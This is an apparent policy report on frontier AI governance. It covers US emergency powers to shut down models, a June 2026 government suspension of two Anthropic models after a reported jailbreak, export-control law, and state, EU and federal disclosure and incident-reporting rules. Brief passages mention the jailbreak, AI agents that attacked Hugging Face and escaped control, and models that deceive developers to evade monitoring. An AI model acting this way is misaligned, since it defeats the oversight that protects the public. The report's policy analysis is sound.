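A technical assessment could make such decisions more consistent. The bill requires one before a final order, but only if the Secretary has published methods for judging the risk, so the Secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing any. The Secretary would also receive evidence from the largest developers' independent evaluators, who would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

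Developers worry most that shutdown powers will be used arbitrarily or politically. A Secretary who serves at the President's pleasure could punish a company that had criticised the administration, or help its competitor. The libertarian Cato Institute complained in a commentary that the administration had effectively forced major models offline in June without public explanation. Foreign governments are also concerned, because an order from Washington can stop a model that their hospitals and businesses use. *Politico* cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

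Expiry dates, written reasons and outside review are meant to prevent such abuse. The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to send each order to Congress within three days and to publish the final ones, with redactions. H.R. 9917 would also require a report to Congress, but it sets no deadline and does not require publication. Neither bill can fully protect a company from the threat of an order. A developer that stood to lose $3.1 billion might give in to an official's demand before any order was issued, leaving nothing for Congress or a court to review.

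Anthropic's draft offers the strongest protection against a bad order, but it adds delay. Mowshowitz also takes the risk of abuse seriously, but argues that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He would let the government take a model down first, then let the company quickly challenge the order in court.

A law could combine the two by drawing on the workplace safety rule. An official could stop a model immediately, but the order would end after five days unless a judge extended it. For the model that earns $25 billion a year, a mistaken order that ended after five days would cost about $340 million in lost revenue instead of $3.1 billion. The judge would have to decide quickly on incomplete evidence and might extend a mistaken order out of caution, but the government could no longer keep a model offline for weeks without a judge's approval.

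## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic cut off all access to its two newest models within hours of a government order. The shutdown is the fullest test so far of whether a developer can stop a model that the public is using.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had applied to date. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that search software for security flaws to fix them before attackers find them.

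### From the warning to the return

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the company that its researchers had found a jailbreak of Fable 5. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, happened to be on a call with White House officials about something else and brought up the finding. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, as Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports. The main events after that were:

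- 12 June: Officials failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Anthropic cut off all users that evening.
- 16 June: Talks in Washington between officials and Anthropic's technical staff ended without agreement.
- 26 June: Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. They included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
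- 30 June: The government lifted the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide.

### How quickly access ended

The best evidence of how quickly the suspension took effect comes from Simon Willison, a programmer whose script sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. His log can be combined with notices from Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which IsDown reproduces in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

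| Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take the models down | |
| 2:30 p.m. | The 90 minutes run out | |
| 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrives | 0 |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 | 3 h 40 min |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 h 5 min |
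| 9:58 p.m. | Willison's last request succeeds | 4 h 37 min |
| 9:59 p.m. | His next request fails | 4 h 38 min |

The 90-minute deadline came from the phone call, not the letter. Anthropic kept both models running past the deadline, and the letter followed almost three hours after it. The shutdown took nearly nine hours from the call and about four and a half from the legally binding order, which took effect immediately.

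Willison's requests kept working for more than an hour after Anthropic's status page announced that the company had suspended access. Anthropic may have cut off some accounts before others, or it may have posted the notice when it began the shutdown. Either way, an official relying on the notice would have thought the model had stopped before it had. Willison's log covers only one account, but Axios also reports that users lost access at about 10 p.m.

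In a single evening, Anthropic withdrew a model it had made available to hundreds of millions of people, which is good evidence that a developer can cut off a hosted model within hours. The engineering may have taken much less than four and a half hours, because Anthropic also had to decide how to comply in that time.

Suspending access to the models was easier than stopping every copy. The order concerned who could use them, and Anthropic tested a new filter on Fable 5 before bringing it back, so it was almost certainly still running the model internally. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a developer could stop a model that had escaped its control, as OpenAI had to do after the Hugging Face attack.

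### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing the models to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). He did not order Anthropic to shut them down. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The requirement therefore covered, for example, a French engineer working in Chicago, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees.

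Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed the engineer in Chicago. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties. Business accounts also posed a problem because an American company might have foreign staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, points out that such staff might reach the model through an internal tool that sends it requests automatically.

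A developer can carry out a narrow order only if it already has the information to tell the affected users from the rest. Anthropic did not have that information, so to comply with an order aimed at foreigners, it also cut off every American customer.

Companies that resold access also had to suspend it. AWS revoked access for all users in all regions, and GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant. Vercel said in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when the model would return. All three kept offering other Claude models. Anthropic restored access through its own services first, on 1 July, and promised that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry would follow as quickly as possible.

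### The dispute over the danger

The administration considered the jailbreak a serious cyber risk. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously.

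Anthropic answered that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Its later tests support its view of the findings in Amazon's report. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

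These are a company's tests of its own product, but at least one outside expert reached a similar conclusion. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Still, the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got the model to do, so it can't rule out that a more skilled user could have obtained something worse with the same technique. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed none of the model's unique hacking abilities, and the government has not published evidence that would settle the matter.

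The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but Lutnick's letter also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had a version with fewer safeguards. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of those added was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

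At first, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. They settled for a new filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often than before during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't publish how much false alarms increased, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justifies them.

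According to Anthropic, government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the case for an emergency order was weak from the start.

The standard that Anthropic is drafting with other companies might make the next dispute shorter. It would score a jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what people can already do with other tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others can find the technique. Anthropic's tests suggest that the jailbreak in this case would score low on the first. With the standard in place, the government might still have disputed that score, but both sides would have had to argue about the same measurements.

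### Whether the suspension reduced misuse

No public evidence shows that misuse fell after the suspension. Showing this would require knowing how many people were using the jailbreak for attacks before 12 June and what they did afterwards. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that it had received no report of a jailbreak leading to a harmful result, so there may have been no such misuse for the suspension to reduce.

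Willison's request returned an error message recommending Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, that model could do everything described in Amazon's report, so the suspension would have done very little to hinder an attacker who wanted only that kind of help.

The suspension could have prevented a worse attack that depended on abilities found only in Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, the technology chief at the software maker Mozilla, grants that an export control "can buy friction and time". Krikorian opposed the order but believed officials who considered the models' hacking abilities a real threat. It is unknown whether anybody was close to using those abilities for an attack.

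### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The licence requirement came in a confidential "is informed" letter, a tool the Commerce Department had used to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, and a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he oddly applied a rule about certain countries to foreigners from every country. He also did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

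The larger question is what Anthropic was exporting. The model weights are the most obvious candidate, but customers never receive them. A control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly, possibly including researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

Rozenshtein suggests that export rules might apply to the model's answers instead. The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include some hacking tools. But most answers contain no such information, and the letter restricted the models as a whole.

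Fable 5's remote users received only its answers. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not alone count as releasing it, because access does not reveal how the technology works. The department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could use distillation to copy the model's abilities, so remote use might eventually give away part of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs of ordinary software, even though skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. Congress also seems to have doubted that existing law was enough. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled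 technology.

Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because the legal authorities it relied on were not designed for publicly available AI systems. Anthropic complied with the order. Another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged it in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

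In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, including Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. Five weeks later, Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and Obernolte the FRONTIER Act.

### What the suspension cost

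Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses depended on it. In GitHub Copilot, business customers could use it only after an administrator enabled it.

Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, gives some evidence of what customers did. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, calculates that Anthropic's share of this traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% two weeks later. The Chinese GLM models reached 6.7%, and the post concludes that they took most of the share Anthropic lost.

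The figures are weaker evidence of switching than they look. GLM-5.2 came out four days after the suspension and would have attracted users anyway. Anthropic's release week was also unusually good. Compared with the week before that, its share was down only 1.5 percentage points, and its total traffic was up by about a fifth because OpenRouter as a whole had grown.

The financial damage seems to have been temporary. Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that the order slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June, but that it then recovered. By July, annualised revenue had reached $65 billion, up from $47 billion in May. Hammond attributes Fable 5's slow uptake since then mainly to its high price and to cheaper models that were good enough for most work.

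Cyber defenders lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software. Mozilla's Firefox team had used Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to fix 271 bugs in one release. More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless because it took tools from defenders without removing the danger. It is hard to estimate how much defenders lost in practice, since the shutdown lasted less than three weeks. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, and only 97 had been patched. Krikorian acknowledges that people to assess and fix flaws are scarcer than reports of them. A short break in finding new flaws may therefore have done limited harm. But the models can also help write fixes, and defenders lost that help too.

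Many of the organisations approved for Mythos were overseas, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing access weakened allies' cyber capabilities. US companies and agencies got Mythos 5 back first. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to international partners.

Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on other people's technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* contrasts the order with a memorandum the administration had issued a week earlier. The memorandum directed US security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system their staff depended on without the government's knowledge and approval. Allied governments that relied on Mythos had no similar protection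 against a US shutdown order.

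## What developers must publish about safety

California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish safety documents since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws that apply from 2027. The European Union has its own rules, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the state laws.

These laws require safety frameworks, which cover all of a company's frontier models, transparency reports, which cover one model each, and incident reports. Companies file incident reports with officials when something has gone wrong, and the public usually never sees them. If a company fears that its models could help somebody create a pathogen, it should explain in its framework how it tests for that and summarise the results for each new model in the transparency report. If a model helped to cause an outbreak, the company would file an incident report.

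### How a voluntary practice became law

Governments first asked for these documents without requiring them. Britain encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted in November 2023, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023).

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies each promised to publish a framework on severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or release the model. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, unless publishing the details would increase the risk or reveal commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

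Although no regulator could enforce the promise, the leading US developers published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares eight companies, lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all dated between April and September 2025. It lists none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

California's legislators treated this record as a reason to pass a law. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they called publishing a framework an industry best practice but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

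SB 53 turned developers' promises to publish safety information and define thresholds into legal duties, but not their promise to hold back a dangerous model. A developer must describe how it weighs the risks before a release, but the law sets no level of risk at which it must withhold the model. A developer that sets such a limit in its own framework must obey it.

### The ten items in a California framework

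Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework. It must describe how the company approaches each of these:

1. using national, international and industry standards
2. setting thresholds for when a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards when the tests show such a risk
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
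5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that staff follow these processes
10. managing catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight

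The company must review the framework at least once a year, but SB 53 does not set standards for how good it has to be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the same point in its July 2025 analysis of the bill, noting that it only required developers to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks. A company with lax thresholds can therefore comply by describing them accurately.

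The framework also only has to address catastrophic risk. SB 53, like the FRONTIER Act, sets the minimum harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight.

This leaves a gap for misuse. If a hacker directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, a human is overseeing the model, so the attack probably falls outside the definition however much damage it does. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was about help with hacking, and SB 53 arguably does not require a framework to cover such help when a person stays in charge. The FRONTIER Act's definition also covers help with cyber weapons. None of the ten items mentions monitoring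 customers for misuse, although a developer could describe such monitoring as a safeguard.

### When a transparency report is due

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A model counts as released once outsiders can use it. Using it internally or giving it to another organisation mainly for testing doesn't count.

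Every frontier developer must publish seven basic facts: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output the model produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. A company can put all this in its usual system card.

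A smaller frontier developer can therefore comply without publishing any safety test results, such as whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent. It does have to disclose which languages the model can write.

The version of the bill that the Assembly committee analysed would have required more. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to explain why it was going ahead. It would also have had to disclose how much time and access outside testers had before release, and any limits on what they could tell the public. Under the final law, a company can say that two outside groups tested the model without disclosing that they had only three days.

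The committee's version would also have required companies to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Under the enacted law, large developers instead send a summary of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The office must keep the summaries confidential, so outsiders learn little about unreleased models, such as one of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

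### Incident reports and their deadlines

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

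- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a loss of control causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Developers do not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until someone is hurt. The committee's version would have required them to report any such theft. The same condition applies to loss of control, which helps explain why California concluded that the Hugging Face attack fell below its reporting threshold.

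Only the definition covering deception can clearly apply before anyone suffers harm, and it concerns the model's behaviour towards its developer. If a company catches a criminal group planning an attack with its model, SB 53 doesn't require it to tell anybody. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it applies only to events that already meet one of the four definitions.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office can share them with legislators, the governor and federal agencies, but the public will see only an annual summary with the companies' names removed, starting in January 2027. So few companies meet the law's definition that readers may still be able to guess who was involved, which gives the office a reason to keep the summary vague.

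### How the other laws differ

| | Start of the duties | Who sees the framework | Who sees the report on each model | Who receives incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 1 January 2026 | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
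| SB 315 (Illinois) | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The state's emergency agency and Attorney General |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later | The EU's AI Office in full, the public at most in summary | The EU's AI Office in full, the public at most in summary | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
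| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Not passed | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | An Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment that largely rewrote it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of SB 53 word for word. The main differences are:

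- The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each item.
- The deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours after the company determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so.
- A large developer must file a statement naming its main owners and contacts before it can develop or operate a frontier model in the state.
- The new office can add publication requirements, including information about an incident after it has happened.

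The last of these could matter most, because New York could make companies publish accounts of their incidents without passing another law.

The shorter deadline of 72 hours would also make reports more useful in an emergency. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A report would have been due on 23 July, two days before the company stopped the main model. But New York and Illinois probably would not have required a report of the attack either, because they copied California's definition of a critical safety incident.

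The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets a 72-hour deadline. It requires large developers to publish the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, to make claims about the models easier to verify. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require yearly outside audits, and companies must publish the results with redactions. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties start a year after the rest.

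The EU's system gives regulators more information and the public less. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), though Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may choose another way. A company that follows the Code must confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and must give the complete framework to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five business days of confirming it. The company also sends the AI Office a report on each model before release, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

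The framework must include several elements that SB 53 does not require. The company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its existing models have reached. It must define the level of risk it considers acceptable and justify that choice. It must also state whether governments have any influence over its decision to release a model. For each new version of the framework, the company must log what changed and why, and at least once a year it must record any occasions when it failed to follow the framework.

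The public sees much less of this, because signatories publish summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Deadlines for incident reports range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, is five days. Unlike the state laws, the Code covers such a theft even if nobody is injured.

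Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. A company could then no longer comply just by describing a weak plan. All frontier developers, not just the large ones, would have to include risk assessments in their transparency reports. The bill would also count any theft of weights or loss of control as a critical safety incident, apparently even if no one was injured. That wording would have made it much harder for OpenAI to argue that it didn't need to report the Hugging Face attack. These provisions are from the July 2026 version of the bill, which predates the revision announced on 19 November.

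### What a developer may withhold

SB 53 allows a developer to redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. New York and Illinois have the same rule. The FRONTIER Act would add "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the grounds for redaction, and that term could cover most of what readers want to know about a company's safeguards.

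Some secrecy is justified. If a developer disclosed in a transparency report that its classifier misses harmful requests in a certain language, attackers could use that language until the developer fixed the problem. Publishing the exact questions in a test for dangerous knowledge can make the test unreliable, because developers may train later models on the answers. And a competitor could learn from a detailed account of how a company trains its models to refuse.

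Much of the useful information would not help an attacker, such as who can veto a release, how long outside testers had to test the model, and whether the company set its threshold before or after it saw the results.

Developers can also withhold information without redacting it. SB 53 requires "summaries" of risk assessments, and a company that leaves an embarrassing result out of a summary doesn't have to justify the omission as it would a redaction. The ban on materially misleading statements limits this somewhat, but outsiders can hardly complain about the omission of a result they don't know about.

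One answer is to let someone trustworthy read the full text and publish a conclusion. In Illinois, auditors will have access to the unredacted documents. A company can require them to read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes, but it must publish a summary of their findings and a redacted copy of their report within 30 days of receiving the report. For example, an auditor could confirm that a redacted passage describes a security weakness and that the company followed the steps its framework requires, without revealing the weakness.

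Publishing a redacted safety framework keeps companies accountable for whether their claims are true, but it is less useful for judging whether their choices are wise. If a company redacts the threshold, readers will know that the model stayed below it, but not whether the threshold was sensible. A regulator that receives the whole framework, like the EU's AI Office, can assess the threshold on the public's behalf.

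### A worked example

Suppose a large developer publishes a framework and then a system card for a new model. The statements below are invented, but SB 53 would allow each kind.

| Statement | Document | SB 53 item | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| We apply our strictest safeguards to any model that helps untrained people complete at least three of five pathogen tasks. | Framework | Thresholds and safeguards | Whether the result in the system card is above or below three |
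| Untrained people using the model completed two of the five tasks. | System card | Results of the assessment | Whether the company followed its rule |
| We involve outside experts where appropriate. | Framework | Use of outside parties | Nothing |
| Outside testers bypassed the safeguards by [removed because the method would help attackers]. | System card | Results, with a redaction | That a weakness existed, but not what it was |
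| We respond promptly to critical safety incidents and may restrict access to a model. | Framework | Response to incidents | Very little |

The statement about pathogen tasks is specific enough for readers to dispute. A biologist might object that five tasks are too few, or that helping people complete even two is alarming. If the company decided after the test that a threshold of three was too strict, it could change it, but it would have to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

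The company could keep its promise to involve outside experts "where appropriate" even if it never found their involvement appropriate. The promise might satisfy California's law, which requires a company to explain how it "approaches" outside assessment. New York would have a stronger argument that the promise is inadequate, because its law requires the company to describe its approach in detail.

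The redaction is easier to defend because the method would help attackers. The company could still have disclosed whether it fixed the weakness before release and whether the testers tried again. Readers who notice the omission can at least ask the company about it.

Neither document explains how the company would shut the model down. The framework mentions restricting access, but not who would order it, how long it would take, or how staff would find every copy. These omissions comply with SB 53 because the legislature dropped the proposal to make developers state whether they could shut a model down.

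The 2025 frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also mixed specific and vague statements, and none described a tested process for stopping every copy of a model.

### Whether federal rules should replace state rules

Congress could set a minimum that states are free to exceed, or it could preempt state rules, which means replacing them and forbidding new ones. In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, and a month later he issued an executive order on a national policy framework (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

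Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of any AI model (DLA Piper (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). Its own rules on transparency and audits would also have expired after three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

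The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws.

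Supporters argue that companies need one set of rules and that the public needs the same protection everywhere. Obernolte says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In an article about the earlier draft, he and Trahan wrote, "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough."

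The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a framework on a public website protects people in Ohio as much as people in California. Illinois lawmakers also estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice. Governor Pritzker presented the Illinois law as a substitute for federal action and told reporters that many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation" (Capitol News Illinois).

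So far, complying with the three states' differing laws is not very burdensome. A developer can write one framework detailed enough for New York and use it in all three states, and it can send every incident report within 72 hours. It would still have to deal with three agencies and file separate ownership statements in New York and Illinois. The burden would grow if the laws became more different, for instance if California passed AB 1 and lowered its computing threshold to a tenth of the others'. California and Illinois evidently value uniform rules, since both laws stop the states' own cities from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

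Replacing the state laws, rather than setting a federal minimum, would stop states from fixing gaps in the rules. When the Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in SB 53's definition of an incident, California could start work on closing it. If the FRONTIER Act had a similar gap, the states could not close it, and Congress has yet to pass any law of this kind. The bill would also exempt some companies from the duty to publish a safety framework. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that spent less than $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish one in California, but would not have to under the bill.

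The state laws already provide a way to avoid duplicate work without Congress preempting them. California can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York allows the same but requires a copy of each report, and Illinois also requires that the federal rule include independent audits. If Congress set a strong minimum, companies could send much the same report everywhere, and states could still act when the minimum proved too low.

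The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's will have taken effect by the time the current session of Congress ends in early January.

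## Whether published safety statements are accurate and kept

A company can fail to publish a safety document, publish a false one, or publish an accurate plan and then ignore it. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test, before release, whether each new model gives help with pathogens. Anyone can check that the framework is on the company's website. But checking the system card's summary of the results requires the original test results, and checking whether the company ran the test before it decided to release the model requires its internal records.

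Outsiders can check publication themselves. For accuracy and compliance, they depend on investigators, auditors or employees. The available and proposed tools differ in what they can establish:

| Tool | What it can establish | Who uses it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 penalties | Whether the company published, told the truth and followed its framework | California's Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
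| SB 53 whistleblower protection | Whether a statement is true or the company kept a promise | Employees who manage the most serious risks | None directly, but an employee can sue over retaliation |
| EU AI Act | Whether the company gave regulators accurate documents and met its duties | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Consumer-protection law | Whether the company deceived its customers | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | Varies by law |
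| FRONTIER Act audit (proposed) | Whether a large developer followed its framework | Outside auditors | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act licensed verifier (proposed) | Whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough | Private organisations with a federal licence | $1 million per violation per day |

### Penalties and whistleblowers in California

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about ten and a half minutes, so bad publicity would probably hurt such a company more than the fine. New York allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

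A false statement does not violate SB 53 if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This exception matters because a company may discover a problem only later. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document of that name, says that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic then retroactively raised its estimate of the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, though it still called the risk low.

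The earlier estimate had therefore overstated how well a safeguard against misuse worked, but Anthropic had apparently believed it. Outsiders learned of the problem only because the company told them, so a fine might have led other companies to keep quiet about such gaps. A court could still ask whether it was reasonable to overlook the problem for eleven months.

Employees may know about a false statement before any official does. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff who report a violation of the law, or a serious danger from catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the ban on retaliation protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson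 who notices the company exaggerating its safeguards would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

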